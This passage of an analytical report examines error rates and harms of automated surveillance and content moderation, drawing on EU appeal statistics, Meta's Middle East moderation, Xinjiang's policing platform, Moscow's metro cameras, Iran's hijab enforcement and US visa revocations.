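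The software made the first mistake, which human reviewers caught within minutes, but their rejection never reached the people who acted. A record that listed only the reviewers' decision would count this incident as a success for human review. Omnilert acknowledged the false positive but said the system had worked as intended because it had quickly passed the image to a person. This fairly describes what the company sold, but the incident still ended with guns pointed at a teenager.

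### Two wrong names for one woman

American immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces on the street and search government records for their names and immigration status. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on court testimony about a woman agents had detained during a raid in Oregon. An agent photographed her twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong.

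Two conflicting answers at least show that something is wrong. A single wrong name would have looked more convincing, and the person may have no way to disprove it. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, told 404 Media in 2025 that immigration officials regard a match as "definitive" and that an agent may ignore a birth certificate if the app indicates that someone is not a citizen. Such a rule would remove the check that makes London's figures so good. The Met knows about its ten false alerts because officers accepted other evidence over the software's result.

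Agents have also photographed protesters and people who follow the agents to film arrests. One observer in Minnesota said in a court declaration that an agent addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later she learned that the government had withdrawn her membership of a programme for faster airport checks. It is unclear which software the agent used or whether the two events were connected. If they were, a correct match harmed her, as one did Nikolay Glukhin in Moscow.

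### What the counts leave out

The fourteen American cases are those in which someone discovered both that the police had the wrong person and that they had used face matching. Police reports often do not mention the face-matching search, so a defendant may never learn of it. Some innocent people plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. Others are questioned or physically searched but never charged, so there is no court file for a journalist to find. There is no national count of face-matching searches, so it is impossible to say whether fourteen is a large or small share.

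London's record includes the number of scans but not how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false alert could also harm a listed person who was never there, because it can log them as present. That may matter little at a shopping centre, but at a banned demonstration the log could become evidence against them.

None of these records measures how well cameras could find dissidents the state does not already know, because a watchlist needs a name and a photograph. A government can add the activists it does know, as the Russian authorities have done with Moscow's metro cameras, and the software may then find them about as reliably as the Met finds people who have skipped court. The government could also photograph a whole demonstration and search for every face in a national database, but such searches have higher error rates.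 Even if every name were right, the list would still include people who were not protesting, such as reporters, commuters who had taken the wrong exit and perhaps a schoolteacher looking for her pupils.

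## What appeal records show about automated content moderation

A police officer can check a face match against an identity card, but the closest equivalent for a post is a review after its author complains. States that punish speech rarely publish the outcomes of these complaints, but EU law requires large social media companies to do so. The result is probably the largest public record of automated decisions about speech. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million decisions that eight platforms filed in a public database in the second half of 2025.

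### From removal to appeal

If a platform in the EU removed the schoolteacher's post, hid it from other people's feeds or suspended her account, the Digital Services Act would require the platform to send her its reasons. The platform would also have to file a record of the decision, without the post itself, in the database.

She then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, under Article 20 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces. Someone who reported a harmful post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Either can take the dispute to a court or to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

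The first decision to remove a post often involves no human review. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and Social Media Today reports that software alone removed 94.1% of them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A 2024 Verfassungsblog article argues that this may allow staff to oversee the process without reading every complaint.

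*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a report by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, gives Instagram's median time for handling a complaint as 12 minutes. The centre could not tell from the platforms' reports whether people or software had reviewed the complaints.

### 165 million complaints

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own rules rather than national or EU law. The appeal records therefore mostly concern company rules, which may be stricter or looser than a government's.

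The table covers the second half of 2025. The complaint figures come from the Danish centre. Trujillo and colleagues collected the error rates in the last two columns, which are the platforms' own stated figures for their automated tools.

| Platform | Complaints per month | Share reversed | Stated precision | Stated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.5 million | 46% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
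| Instagram | 1.4 million | 40% | 97% | 73% |
| Facebook | 1.1 million | 30% | 96% | 52% |
| X | 105,000 | 6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube | 67,000 | 27% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | 55,000 | 28% | 96% | 93% |
| LinkedIn | 25,000 | 69% | 98% | 87% |
| Snapchat | 21,000 | 12% | 94% | 95% |

The reversal rate depends on who complains and which complaints are decided, so it can't be read as an error rate. X has the lowest rate mainly because three out of four complaints there never reached a decision. LinkedIn has the highest, but it mostly acts against fake accounts, and people who run thousands of bots probably don't contest each suspension. Those who do complain are more likely to be real users whom the software mistook for bots.

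In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate. He calculates that very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in those six months. That figure partly reflects decisions about product listings, because it includes shopping sites, where the rates are much higher (93.5% at SHEIN and 90.3% at Google Shopping).

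### The same mistakes, four reversal rates

If a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of them by mistake, 10% of its removals are wrong. The reversal rate on appeal may differ from 10%, because it depends on who appeals and how carefully the platform reviews the appeals.

| Who appeals | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of those wrongly removed, 2% of the others | 380 | 200 | 53% |
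| The same people, but reviewers miss half the mistakes | 380 | 100 | 26% |
| 2% of both groups | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 1% of those wrongly removed, 2% of the others | 190 | 10 | 5% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the third row, where both groups are equally likely to appeal and the reviewers make no mistakes. In the second row, worse reviewing makes the platform look better. The fourth row may be closest to conditions in a surveillance state, where an innocent person has good reason not to draw attention to a post the authorities dislike.

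A sample of removals avoids this problem because it includes removals that nobody appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company has reviewers judge such a sample again, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram.

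Facebook's 30% reversal rate is compatible with these figures. If 10% of removals are wrong and reviewers judge every appeal correctly, people would only have to be about four times as likely to appeal a wrongful removal as a correct one to produce that rate. If 4% are wrong, as implied by the 96% precision Facebook stated for its automated tools in the EU, they would have to be about ten times as likely.

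Even a well-measured average may reveal little about political speech. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million posts for incitement with 60% precision, its overall precision would be 91%, even though 40% of the incitement removals were wrong. Meta calculates precision separately for each type of violation for this reason, but its headline figure combines them.

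Meta's reviewers also judge the sample by Meta's own rules, so removals under a bad rule, such as the one on Goebbels quotations, count as correct.

The average can also hide sudden failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period", but does not give the number of posts affected.

### How reliable the published figures are

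Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a standard template for their reports. The European Commission expected the template to make it possible to check the reports against the database (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Trujillo and colleagues compared the two and found substantial inconsistencies for all eight platforms.

YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its rules, but the database contained only 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, against 150,000 in the database. X reported nearly 21 million and filed none of them. For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the two figures differed by less than 10%.

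The database's records of automation are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X usually acted on the day the post appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably use the database to compare software's mistakes with people's.

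Some of the stated error rates also need careful reading. Facebook put the accuracy of its tools at 100% and their detection rate at 52%. Both can be true after rounding, because so few posts break the rules that missing half of them hardly affects accuracy. YouTube's detection rate of 0.15% would mean that its tools missed about 998 of every 1,000 violations, but YouTube probably calculated something different from what the template asked for.

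Analysts can also get different results from the same filings. Maynard counts 7 million complaints to YouTube in six months and says YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of them. The Danish centre's figures imply about 400,000 complaints, with decisions reversed in 27%. The difference may arise because YouTube reports advertisements separately in several parts of its filing. A reader who sees only one rate would have no reason to suspect a problem.

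### When the platform sends no evidence

Few disputes go further than the platform's own complaint system. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but many of the losses may have been procedural.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes how the centre, a certified out-of-court body, reviews disputed moderation decisions. The centre asks the platform for the post and checks whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, it can decide for the user by default.

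The appeals body made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were default decisions. It examined the content in the other 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. Counting default decisions as reversals would raise the rate to 88%. A default decision is evidence that the platform failed to cooperate, but it does not show whether the post broke the rules.

Suspended users fared worst. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them, about 2%. The centre asks only for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but platforms sometimes replied that they could not find it, and sometimes sent the text of the user's profile instead. Across all platforms, the centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine, compared with 52% for removed posts.

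In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report a similar pattern at User Rights, a German out-of-court dispute body where some of them work. In cases where the platform was supposed to supply the restricted post, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information. Users who win may still not get a remedy. TikTok's handling of the disputed content matched the body's decision in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.

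Users can also have trouble supplying evidence. The teacher, for example, would want to send her photograph of the wall. *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, from Slaughter and May, reports the Commission's provisional view that Meta's complaint system makes it hard for people to explain why they disagree. Meta denies breaking the law.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts

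The EU's rules require error rates only for the official languages of its member states, which do not include Arabic or Hebrew. Some of the best evidence about wrongful removal of political speech comes from investigations of posts in these two languages.

After fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR reported in September 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user, while leaving up too much harmful content in Hebrew. One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta had also sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect.

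In another error, a contractor's employee added the hashtag #AlAqsa to a block list after taking it from a US government sanctions list that included the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades. Al-Aqsa is also one of Islam's holiest mosques, and some of the events people were discussing had taken place there. BSR found several kinds of unintentional bias at Meta but no deliberate bias. Of BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part, promised to study six, and rejected one.

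The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta normally hid Instagram comments as hostile speech only when its software was at least 80% certain. When war began in October 2023, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If those scores were true probabilities, the drop from 80% to 25% would mean that Meta had gone from treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a missed violation to treating it as a third as bad. The newspaper also reported that Meta now had a Hebrew classifier but was not using it on Instagram comments because it had too little data for the classifier to work properly.

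In December 2023, Human Rights Watch published a review of 1,050 cases from October and November in which Meta had removed or suppressed peaceful posts about Israel and Palestine. All but one supported Palestinians. Meta had removed comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" as spam, so a breakdown of errors by type of violation would not have separated them from bulk advertising. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeal function did not work, so those cases could not affect any reversal rate.

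Meta denied systematically suppressing one side and said that about 1,000 examples were very few compared with everything people had posted about the war. That objection is fair if the review is used to measure how often Meta erred, because Human Rights Watch had publicly asked people to send in cases and acknowledged that they did not necessarily reflect removals overall. The review is much stronger evidence that Meta repeatedly mistook ordinary political slogans for violations, and BSR had found similar problems a year earlier.

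The Oversight Board examined Meta's removal of two videos from the same war. On Instagram, software removed a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Software also rejected the user's appeal, because a classifier rated the video as very likely to break the rules. The original removal had relied on a classifier's score too, so the appeal repeated the mistake. On Facebook, Meta removed a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta restored both videos with warning screens after the Board took up the cases.

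Meta later relaxed another rule, which treated the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr", as praise whenever someone used it about a person on Meta's list of dangerous individuals. Arabic speakers also use the word in news reports and for victims of violence. The Oversight Board reported in 2024 that *shaheed* accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. That July, Meta agreed to stop removing posts for the word alone and to look for other signs of support for violence.

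### Harmful posts left up

Platforms also wrongly leave posts up. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of 1,433 disputes (70%) about posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Hundreds of disputes concerned racist comments after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The centre had examined 20 of these by the time of its report and found that all 20 broke Meta's rules, but several were still online.

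Like any other reversal rate, the 70% depends on which decisions people dispute. Where the centre examined the content of posts that platforms had left up, three campaign groups brought nearly half of the disputes, and they presumably chose clear violations. The figure therefore does not mean that platforms wrongly leave up 70% of the posts that users report as hate speech.

The Danish centre also found that Facebook took nine actions for every 100 items that ordinary users reported as illegal, and three for every 100 reported by "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators recognise as experts on illegal content. TikTok took 62 for every 100 from trusted flaggers. Three in 100 is low for reports from recognised experts, though some of the difference between the platforms may come from what people report to each.

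In January 2025, Meta announced that it would require more certainty before its software removed posts and would rely more on user reports for less serious violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that, by Meta's account, enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

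But a platform can halve its mistakes by removing half as much, without becoming more accurate. Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals in categories such as hateful content and bullying fell by as much as 50%. In the EU, a Danish advocacy group cited by the government centre found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram by 74% during 2025.

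The measured increase in harmful content was small on average. Meta estimated that violent and graphic content rose from 6 or 7 in every 10,000 views on Facebook to about 9, and that bullying and harassment rose from 6 or 7 to 7 or 8. Meta attributed part of the increase in violent content to its efforts to reduce mistakes. It later changed how reviewers label such content, so its newer figures are not directly comparable.

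An average over all views also hides harm that falls mainly on one group. In Myanmar, people used Facebook for years to spread hatred of Rohingya Muslims before soldiers drove hundreds of thousands of them from the country in 2017. The company employed very few reviewers who could read Burmese, and it admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

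## Case studies of states that use these systems against dissent

The evidence on states that punish dissent comes mostly from leaked files, court records and accounts by people the police have stopped, rather than from appeal records. These sources show plenty of errors, but many of the people harmed had done what the software reported, such as phoning a sister abroad or joining a protest, and the government chose to treat that as a threat.

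### Xinjiang's police app

By credible estimates, the Chinese government has held up to a million people in "political education" camps in the north-western region of Xinjiang since late 2016. Most are Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. Officials choose many of the detainees with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and home visits and sends officials the names of people to investigate.

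Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the app that officials use to receive the names of people selected by the central system and to report back. The organisation obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. The researchers could not connect to the central system without a password, so they saw the app's menus, questions and source code but not the calculations that select people.

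The app lists 36 types of people who need special attention and 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. The authorities are also suspicious of people who often avoid the front door or do not socialise with their neighbours. The platform alerts officers when a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, when a phone disappears from the network, or when the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner. Officers may also have to investigate someone whose relative has a new phone number.

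Nearly all of this behaviour has innocent explanations, and the app's designers knew some of them. An officer who asks why a household is using more electricity can choose "renovation", "farmer" or new appliances from a menu. But the menu also includes "no explanation", which counts as suspicious, so a family that doesn't know why its bill went up could be in trouble.

Sending someone to a camp requires a decision by officials, but some other penalties follow almost automatically. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had recently left police detention when he set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall. Officers took him to a police station and told him to avoid public places. When he protested that he had been able to go out the week before, they said the list changed every day. Nobody at the station seems to have considered whether he belonged on it.

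### What officials did with the flags

The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four southern prefectures during one week in June 2017.

| Outcome | People | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
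| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin has no category for people whom officials cleared. Even if they cleared everyone in the last row, they rejected fewer than 2% of the flags. Officials who checked air passengers in the EU rejected more than 80% of their matches. The officials in Xinjiang were probably not looking for reasons to let people go, since their platform is unlikely to have been so much more accurate.

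Officials had reasons to doubt the data. The same bulletin lists people who had moved away, phones registered under other names, and living people using the identity documents of the dead. Yet the Party committee called cases that were hard to check "risks within risks" and told officials to work harder on them. A mistake in a register could therefore make a person look more dangerous.

The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) describes a search of 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Kuai Ya, an app for sharing files between phones. The platform picked out 40,557 people with "harmful tags", but the bulletin's breakdown includes only 32 who had joined terrorist organisations, fewer than one in 1,000 of those tagged. Officials were to put people in "concentrated training" if they could not rule out suspicion straight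 away. In the threshold formula, this rule sets the probability needed for detention close to zero.

China's embassy in London called the leaked documents a fabrication. ETV Bharat reports that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which published them, had compared signatures, consulted experts and confirmed the contents with former detainees and camp employees.

### Reasons for detention

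Other leaks show the reasons officials recorded for detaining individuals. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. The entry for a woman the organisation calls Ms T gives "links to sensitive countries" as the reason and mentions four calls from a foreign number, on which researchers reached her sister.

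The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for only about 10% of the detentions, and did not accuse even these people of violence. About four in five of this group were on the list because of a relative. Only about 2% of all detainees were there for extremist material they had downloaded or shared themselves. The detainees also included a man who had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and a person who had lost an identity card that somebody else then used.

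A second list, from Karakax county, covers 311 people with relatives who had gone abroad and not returned. According to the Uyghur Human Rights Project (2020), the recorded reasons for suspicion included having a beard and having "applied for a passport and didn't leave the country". *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) matches 337 people in the document with other records and finds that 74.3% of the 311 eventually received a verdict of "release". Officials were not admitting a mistake when they gave this verdict, so the figure is not a reversal rate. People generally had to spend at least a year in a camp first, and many then went into forced labour or remained under close watch.

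Ms T's case shows why error rates are of little use for understanding Xinjiang. She was a false positive if the platform was meant to find terrorists, but a correct match if it was meant to find people with foreign contacts. More accurate software would have helped the person with the lost identity card, but it would still have flagged Ms T.

### Why simple rules were enough

The platform uses advanced software to recognise faces and vehicles, but Human Rights Watch found that much of it appears to work by simple rules of the form "if a, then b". For example, if the driver is not the car's registered owner, an officer should investigate. Sania and colleagues also conclude that simple rules, rather than predictions learned from data, determined the detentions.

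A learned classifier needs examples of the people it is supposed to find, and real terrorists are rare. The American SKYNET programme had only seven examples. Rules avoid this problem because an official can decide that applying for a passport is suspicious, and the platform can then find everyone who has applied. A government that wants more detainees can add another rule. Rules are also easy to pass down a hierarchy, because a village policeman can understand "has a relative abroad" better than a score of 0.83.

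An official told Human Rights Watch that local arrest quotas in Xinjiang led his colleagues to detain people at random, including drunks, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours, and to accuse them of extremism. No algorithm had mistaken these people for extremists. Officials could use the accusation to fill their quotas because the category was so vague.

The app may not show the whole system. Human Rights Watch could not determine how far the central platform used more complex algorithms, and one bulletin mentions "weights" for different tags, which could mean some kind of score. Sania and colleagues report that the platform used facial expressions and even skin pores as indicators of criminality, which would be weaker evidence than the scowls discussed earlier. Still, most of the documented reasons for detention are facts that a clerk could look up.

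Human review did eventually protect some people, because some officials stopped checking thoroughly. The same official said that he and his colleagues grew tired of the endless checks. When they were sent to find out why the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had just been working in the fields. If he said yes, they filled in the form and left. His account gives some support to the view that autocrats depend on enforcers who can shirk.

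### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan froze customers' deposits. Some customers planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June to demand their money. Their health codes turned red, although they had not been infected or in contact with anyone who was. A red code could keep them off trains and out of public buildings.

Customers posted screenshots, and the story spread quickly. The city's Communist Party discipline office investigated and announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authority. It punished five officials.

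Someone chose to target the depositors, and every station gate and shop entrance with a code scanner then applied the penalty automatically, whatever the reason for it. The case also shows that an authoritarian government sometimes corrects an abuse, at least when many people can prove it with a picture of their phone. In July depositors did gather in Zhengzhou, where men in plain clothes attacked them.

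### Moscow's metro

Moscow had about 175,000 cameras with live facial recognition by September 2020, according to the European Court of Human Rights. The authorities introduced a system called Sfera in the metro as a modern way to pay fares. It compares passengers' faces with a database and alerts the police to matches.

Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* draws on more than 2,000 court cases and interviews with 29 people police had stopped in the metro. Facial recognition cameras helped police arrest hundreds of protesters, most of them after demonstrations in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police also began stopping people before they could protest.

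The Russian human rights group OVD-Info recorded at least 141 of these preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* puts 37 of them on Victory Day in May and 43 on Russia's national day in June, so more than half took place on these two holidays. OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) counts at least 595 known uses of facial recognition against dissenters, of which the 141 detentions are only a part. The group cannot know about people who never came forward.

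Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in a Moscow square with a poster calling for peace in Ukraine. Just over a week later, police stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest, released him, and detained him again on his way home. They stopped him again in June, August and September. Police also stopped a man who was going to the theatre with his wife and children, and a woman who was taking her mother to the doctor. They held Reuters' interviewees for between 10 minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them.

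These people were critics of the Kremlin, and most had protested before, so the cameras had identified them correctly. But the flag was often wrong as a prediction that they would protest that day. This probably mattered little to the police, because holding a theatregoer for a few hours takes them almost no effort, and a protest on Victory Day would have been embarrassing.

The watchlist also included people who had only reported on protests. Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021) describes how police used facial recognition to find people who had attended a rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and detained at least three journalists who had covered it. In 2022 a journalist named Ivanov told IPI, a press freedom organisation, that police had stopped him as he entered the metro. The officers knew only that Sfera had flagged him. He had previously been detained while covering an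 anti-war demonstration, and his news outlet later worked out that the system's photograph came from its own Telegram post about his release.

An officer carried out each of these detentions but could check only that the face was right. Officers who don't know why a person is on the list cannot judge whether he should be there, so their involvement does not amount to human review.

Facial recognition sometimes identifies the wrong person. In April 2026, police in St Petersburg detained a rock singer, Dmitry Galyaminsky, because the software had matched him with Dmytro Gordon, a Ukrainian journalist wanted in Russia. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest* reports that an officer felt his face and hair to check for make-up or a wig. The police released him after his documents showed who he was. London's police count errors of this kind, which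 are much easier to correct than an entry on a political watchlist.

The watchlist has since grown to cover conscription. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reports a rights group's claim that when a man contests his call-up in court, the enlistment office marks him in government databases as a draft dodger. The cameras can then lead police to him. One 19-year-old detained this way found about 20 other young men in the same position at the conscription centre. If the group is right, the software identifies the men correctly, but their records are false. The mark may be a clerical shortcut or a deliberate way to discourage appeals, but either way it punishes men for using a legal right.

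Russia's clearest automated penalty applies to men called up for military service. In Moscow and some other regions, the authorities now issue draft notices only online. A notice counts as delivered as soon as it is posted, and the man is automatically barred from leaving the country, whether or not he has read it.

### Proving that a camera was involved

Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of an activist, had to convince the European Court of Human Rights that police had used facial recognition. Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The Court inferred that they had used it because they identified him in less than two days from pictures that did not give his name, and never explained how. The government also did not deny using the software, and it cited a decree on metro cameras as part of its legal justification.

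Glukhin had to give notice only because the Russian courts counted the cardboard figure as a "quickly (de)assembled object". His fine was about €283. The Court later ordered Russia to pay him €9,800 in damages. Russia has refused to comply with such rulings, even in cases that predate September 2022, when it stopped being bound by the European Convention.

Russian courts have rejected most known legal challenges in these cases. By the end of 2022, people detained in the metro had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help, and the lower courts rejected every claim whose outcome the group knew. In the protest cases in Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, about 90% of the appeals against 153 guilty verdicts failed.

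### Iran's text messages

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In April 2023 the national police chief, Ahmadreza Radan, announced that police would use facial recognition to identify unveiled women on the street and report them to the courts, according to Amnesty International (2023). When roadside cameras show an unveiled woman in a car, police send a warning by text message to the vehicle's registered owner.

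An official said police had sent more than 991,000 of these messages by mid-June. The National (2023) reports that a second offence would lead to the vehicle being confiscated and a third to court. A later account on the Alliance of Iranian Women's website says instead that police impound a car for up to four weeks after three warnings. The messages seem to be largely automatic, but police still have to take the car.

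Iran's camera enforcement of the hijab law in cars has also mistakenly flagged men. The BBC's *'Your car will be confiscated': Iran women defy hijab law despite threats* reports that one man sent in a photograph of his long hair and said he had been alone when the camera flagged him. Iran International's *Tehran Police Warn Long-Haired Male Football Coach Over His Hijab* reports that Arifi, the coach, was flagged in a friend's car. Mohammad-Ali Abtahi, a cleric and former vice-president, was also alone in his car when he was flagged. Sinaiee's *Iran's Police Sends 'Hijab Warning' Text Messages To Men* quotes his joke that he must have been flagged for not wearing his turban.

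The long hair suggests that software, or a person looking at a blurred picture, treated visible hair as evidence of an unveiled woman. Other errors must have had a different cause. During an earlier wave of warnings in the pandemic, IranWire reported that some had reached elderly people who had not left home for weeks and people who were nowhere near the place mentioned. A misread number plate or an outdated vehicle register could explain those errors.

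Some flags come from members of the public rather than cameras. UN investigators obtained a police app called Nazer, which lets people report an unveiled woman in a vehicle. AccessWDUN quotes their finding that the user can enter the place, time and number plate, and that the app then flags the vehicle and sends its owner a text "in real-time". A neighbour with a grudge could probably produce a false positive easily. The BBC mentions a website where recipients can contest the alleged offence, but a driver may find it hard to prove afterwards that a passenger was veiled.

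Nobody has published an error rate, and these anecdotes are not enough to estimate one. But at the same accuracy, a smaller share of flags would be wrong than in a search for rare dissidents, because many Iranian women were defying the law. Suppose that one car in ten carried an unveiled woman, and that the system caught 80% of those cars and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. About 90% of its flags would be correct. Of 991,000 messages, roughly 100,000 would then be mistakes, and most of the harm would come from the other 890,000, which would be accurate warnings to people connected with a woman who had shown her hair.

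### Visas and speech in the United States

In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Officials would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Later that month the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he might have revoked more than 300 visas.

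Software would face the same problem here as in the schoolteacher's case. It would have to distinguish support for Hamas from sympathy for Palestinians, from news reports and from quotation, and the tests of language models suggest that it would often fail. But there is little public evidence of what the AI did or of whether it selected any of the best-known targets.

The best evidence about how people were selected comes from a lawsuit by two academic associations. At trial in July 2025, an immigration official testified that analysts had examined more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that lists people it accuses of hatred of Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote reports on between 100 and 200 people. This testimony suggests that activists compiled most of the names and civil servants reviewed them by hand.

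One of the people arrested was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. She was detained for about six weeks. The Washington Post reported that a State Department memo written before her arrest had found no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or supported a terrorist organisation. If the government was looking for supporters of terrorism, it had evidence that she was a false positive, but it used a broader power to act against her.

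In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by deliberately targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. In January 2026 he ordered protection for members of the associations that had sued. That same month an appeals court ruled against Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University activist whom agents had arrested in 2025, holding that the lower court that freed him had no jurisdiction. A person's protection could depend on which court heard the case and at what stage.

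The errors in a separate operation in spring 2025 were more ordinary. Immigration officials ran about 1.3 million foreign students' names through an FBI crime database and got some 6,400 matches. They cancelled thousands of students' official records, which put their right to stay in the country in doubt. One student's match was a reckless driving charge that had not led to a conviction. After students won a series of court orders, the government began restoring the records within weeks.

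The two operations need different remedies. Reading each file before cancelling a record could have prevented many of the database errors, but it did not prevent Öztürk's case, where someone had read the file.

### India

Indian police have used facial recognition on crowds for several years. After deadly riots in Delhi in 2020, which followed months of protest against a new citizenship law, the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people. Police had compared footage with photographs from voter records and driving licences, so the database included people who had never been in trouble with the police.

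Delhi's police said in 2022 that they treated a similarity score of 80% or more as a match, in reply to freedom of information requests from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group. They could still investigate a person with a lower score if other evidence supported the match. Like the London threshold of 0.64, the 80% measures similarity, not the probability that a match is right. The police have not published an error rate for protests, and in 2018 they told a court that their software was only about 2% accurate at finding missing children.

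The possible penalties go beyond arrest. During farmers' protests in February 2024, police in Haryana said they would seek to cancel the passports and visas of people whom cameras and drones had recorded causing trouble. In January 2026 Delhi's police announced glasses with built-in facial recognition for officers guarding the Republic Day parade. Officers could also wear the glasses at protests, and anyone misidentified would be standing a few metres from an armed policeman.

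### Does surveillance help rulers?

Individual cases of harm don't show whether surveillance strengthens a government. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2021) studied the Golden Shield Project, which gave police in different Chinese counties shared databases and new surveillance tools at different times. Where the project arrived, security spending and arrests of political activists rose, while spending on public goods fell. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from everyone else has to keep the whole population content, but that once he can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest.

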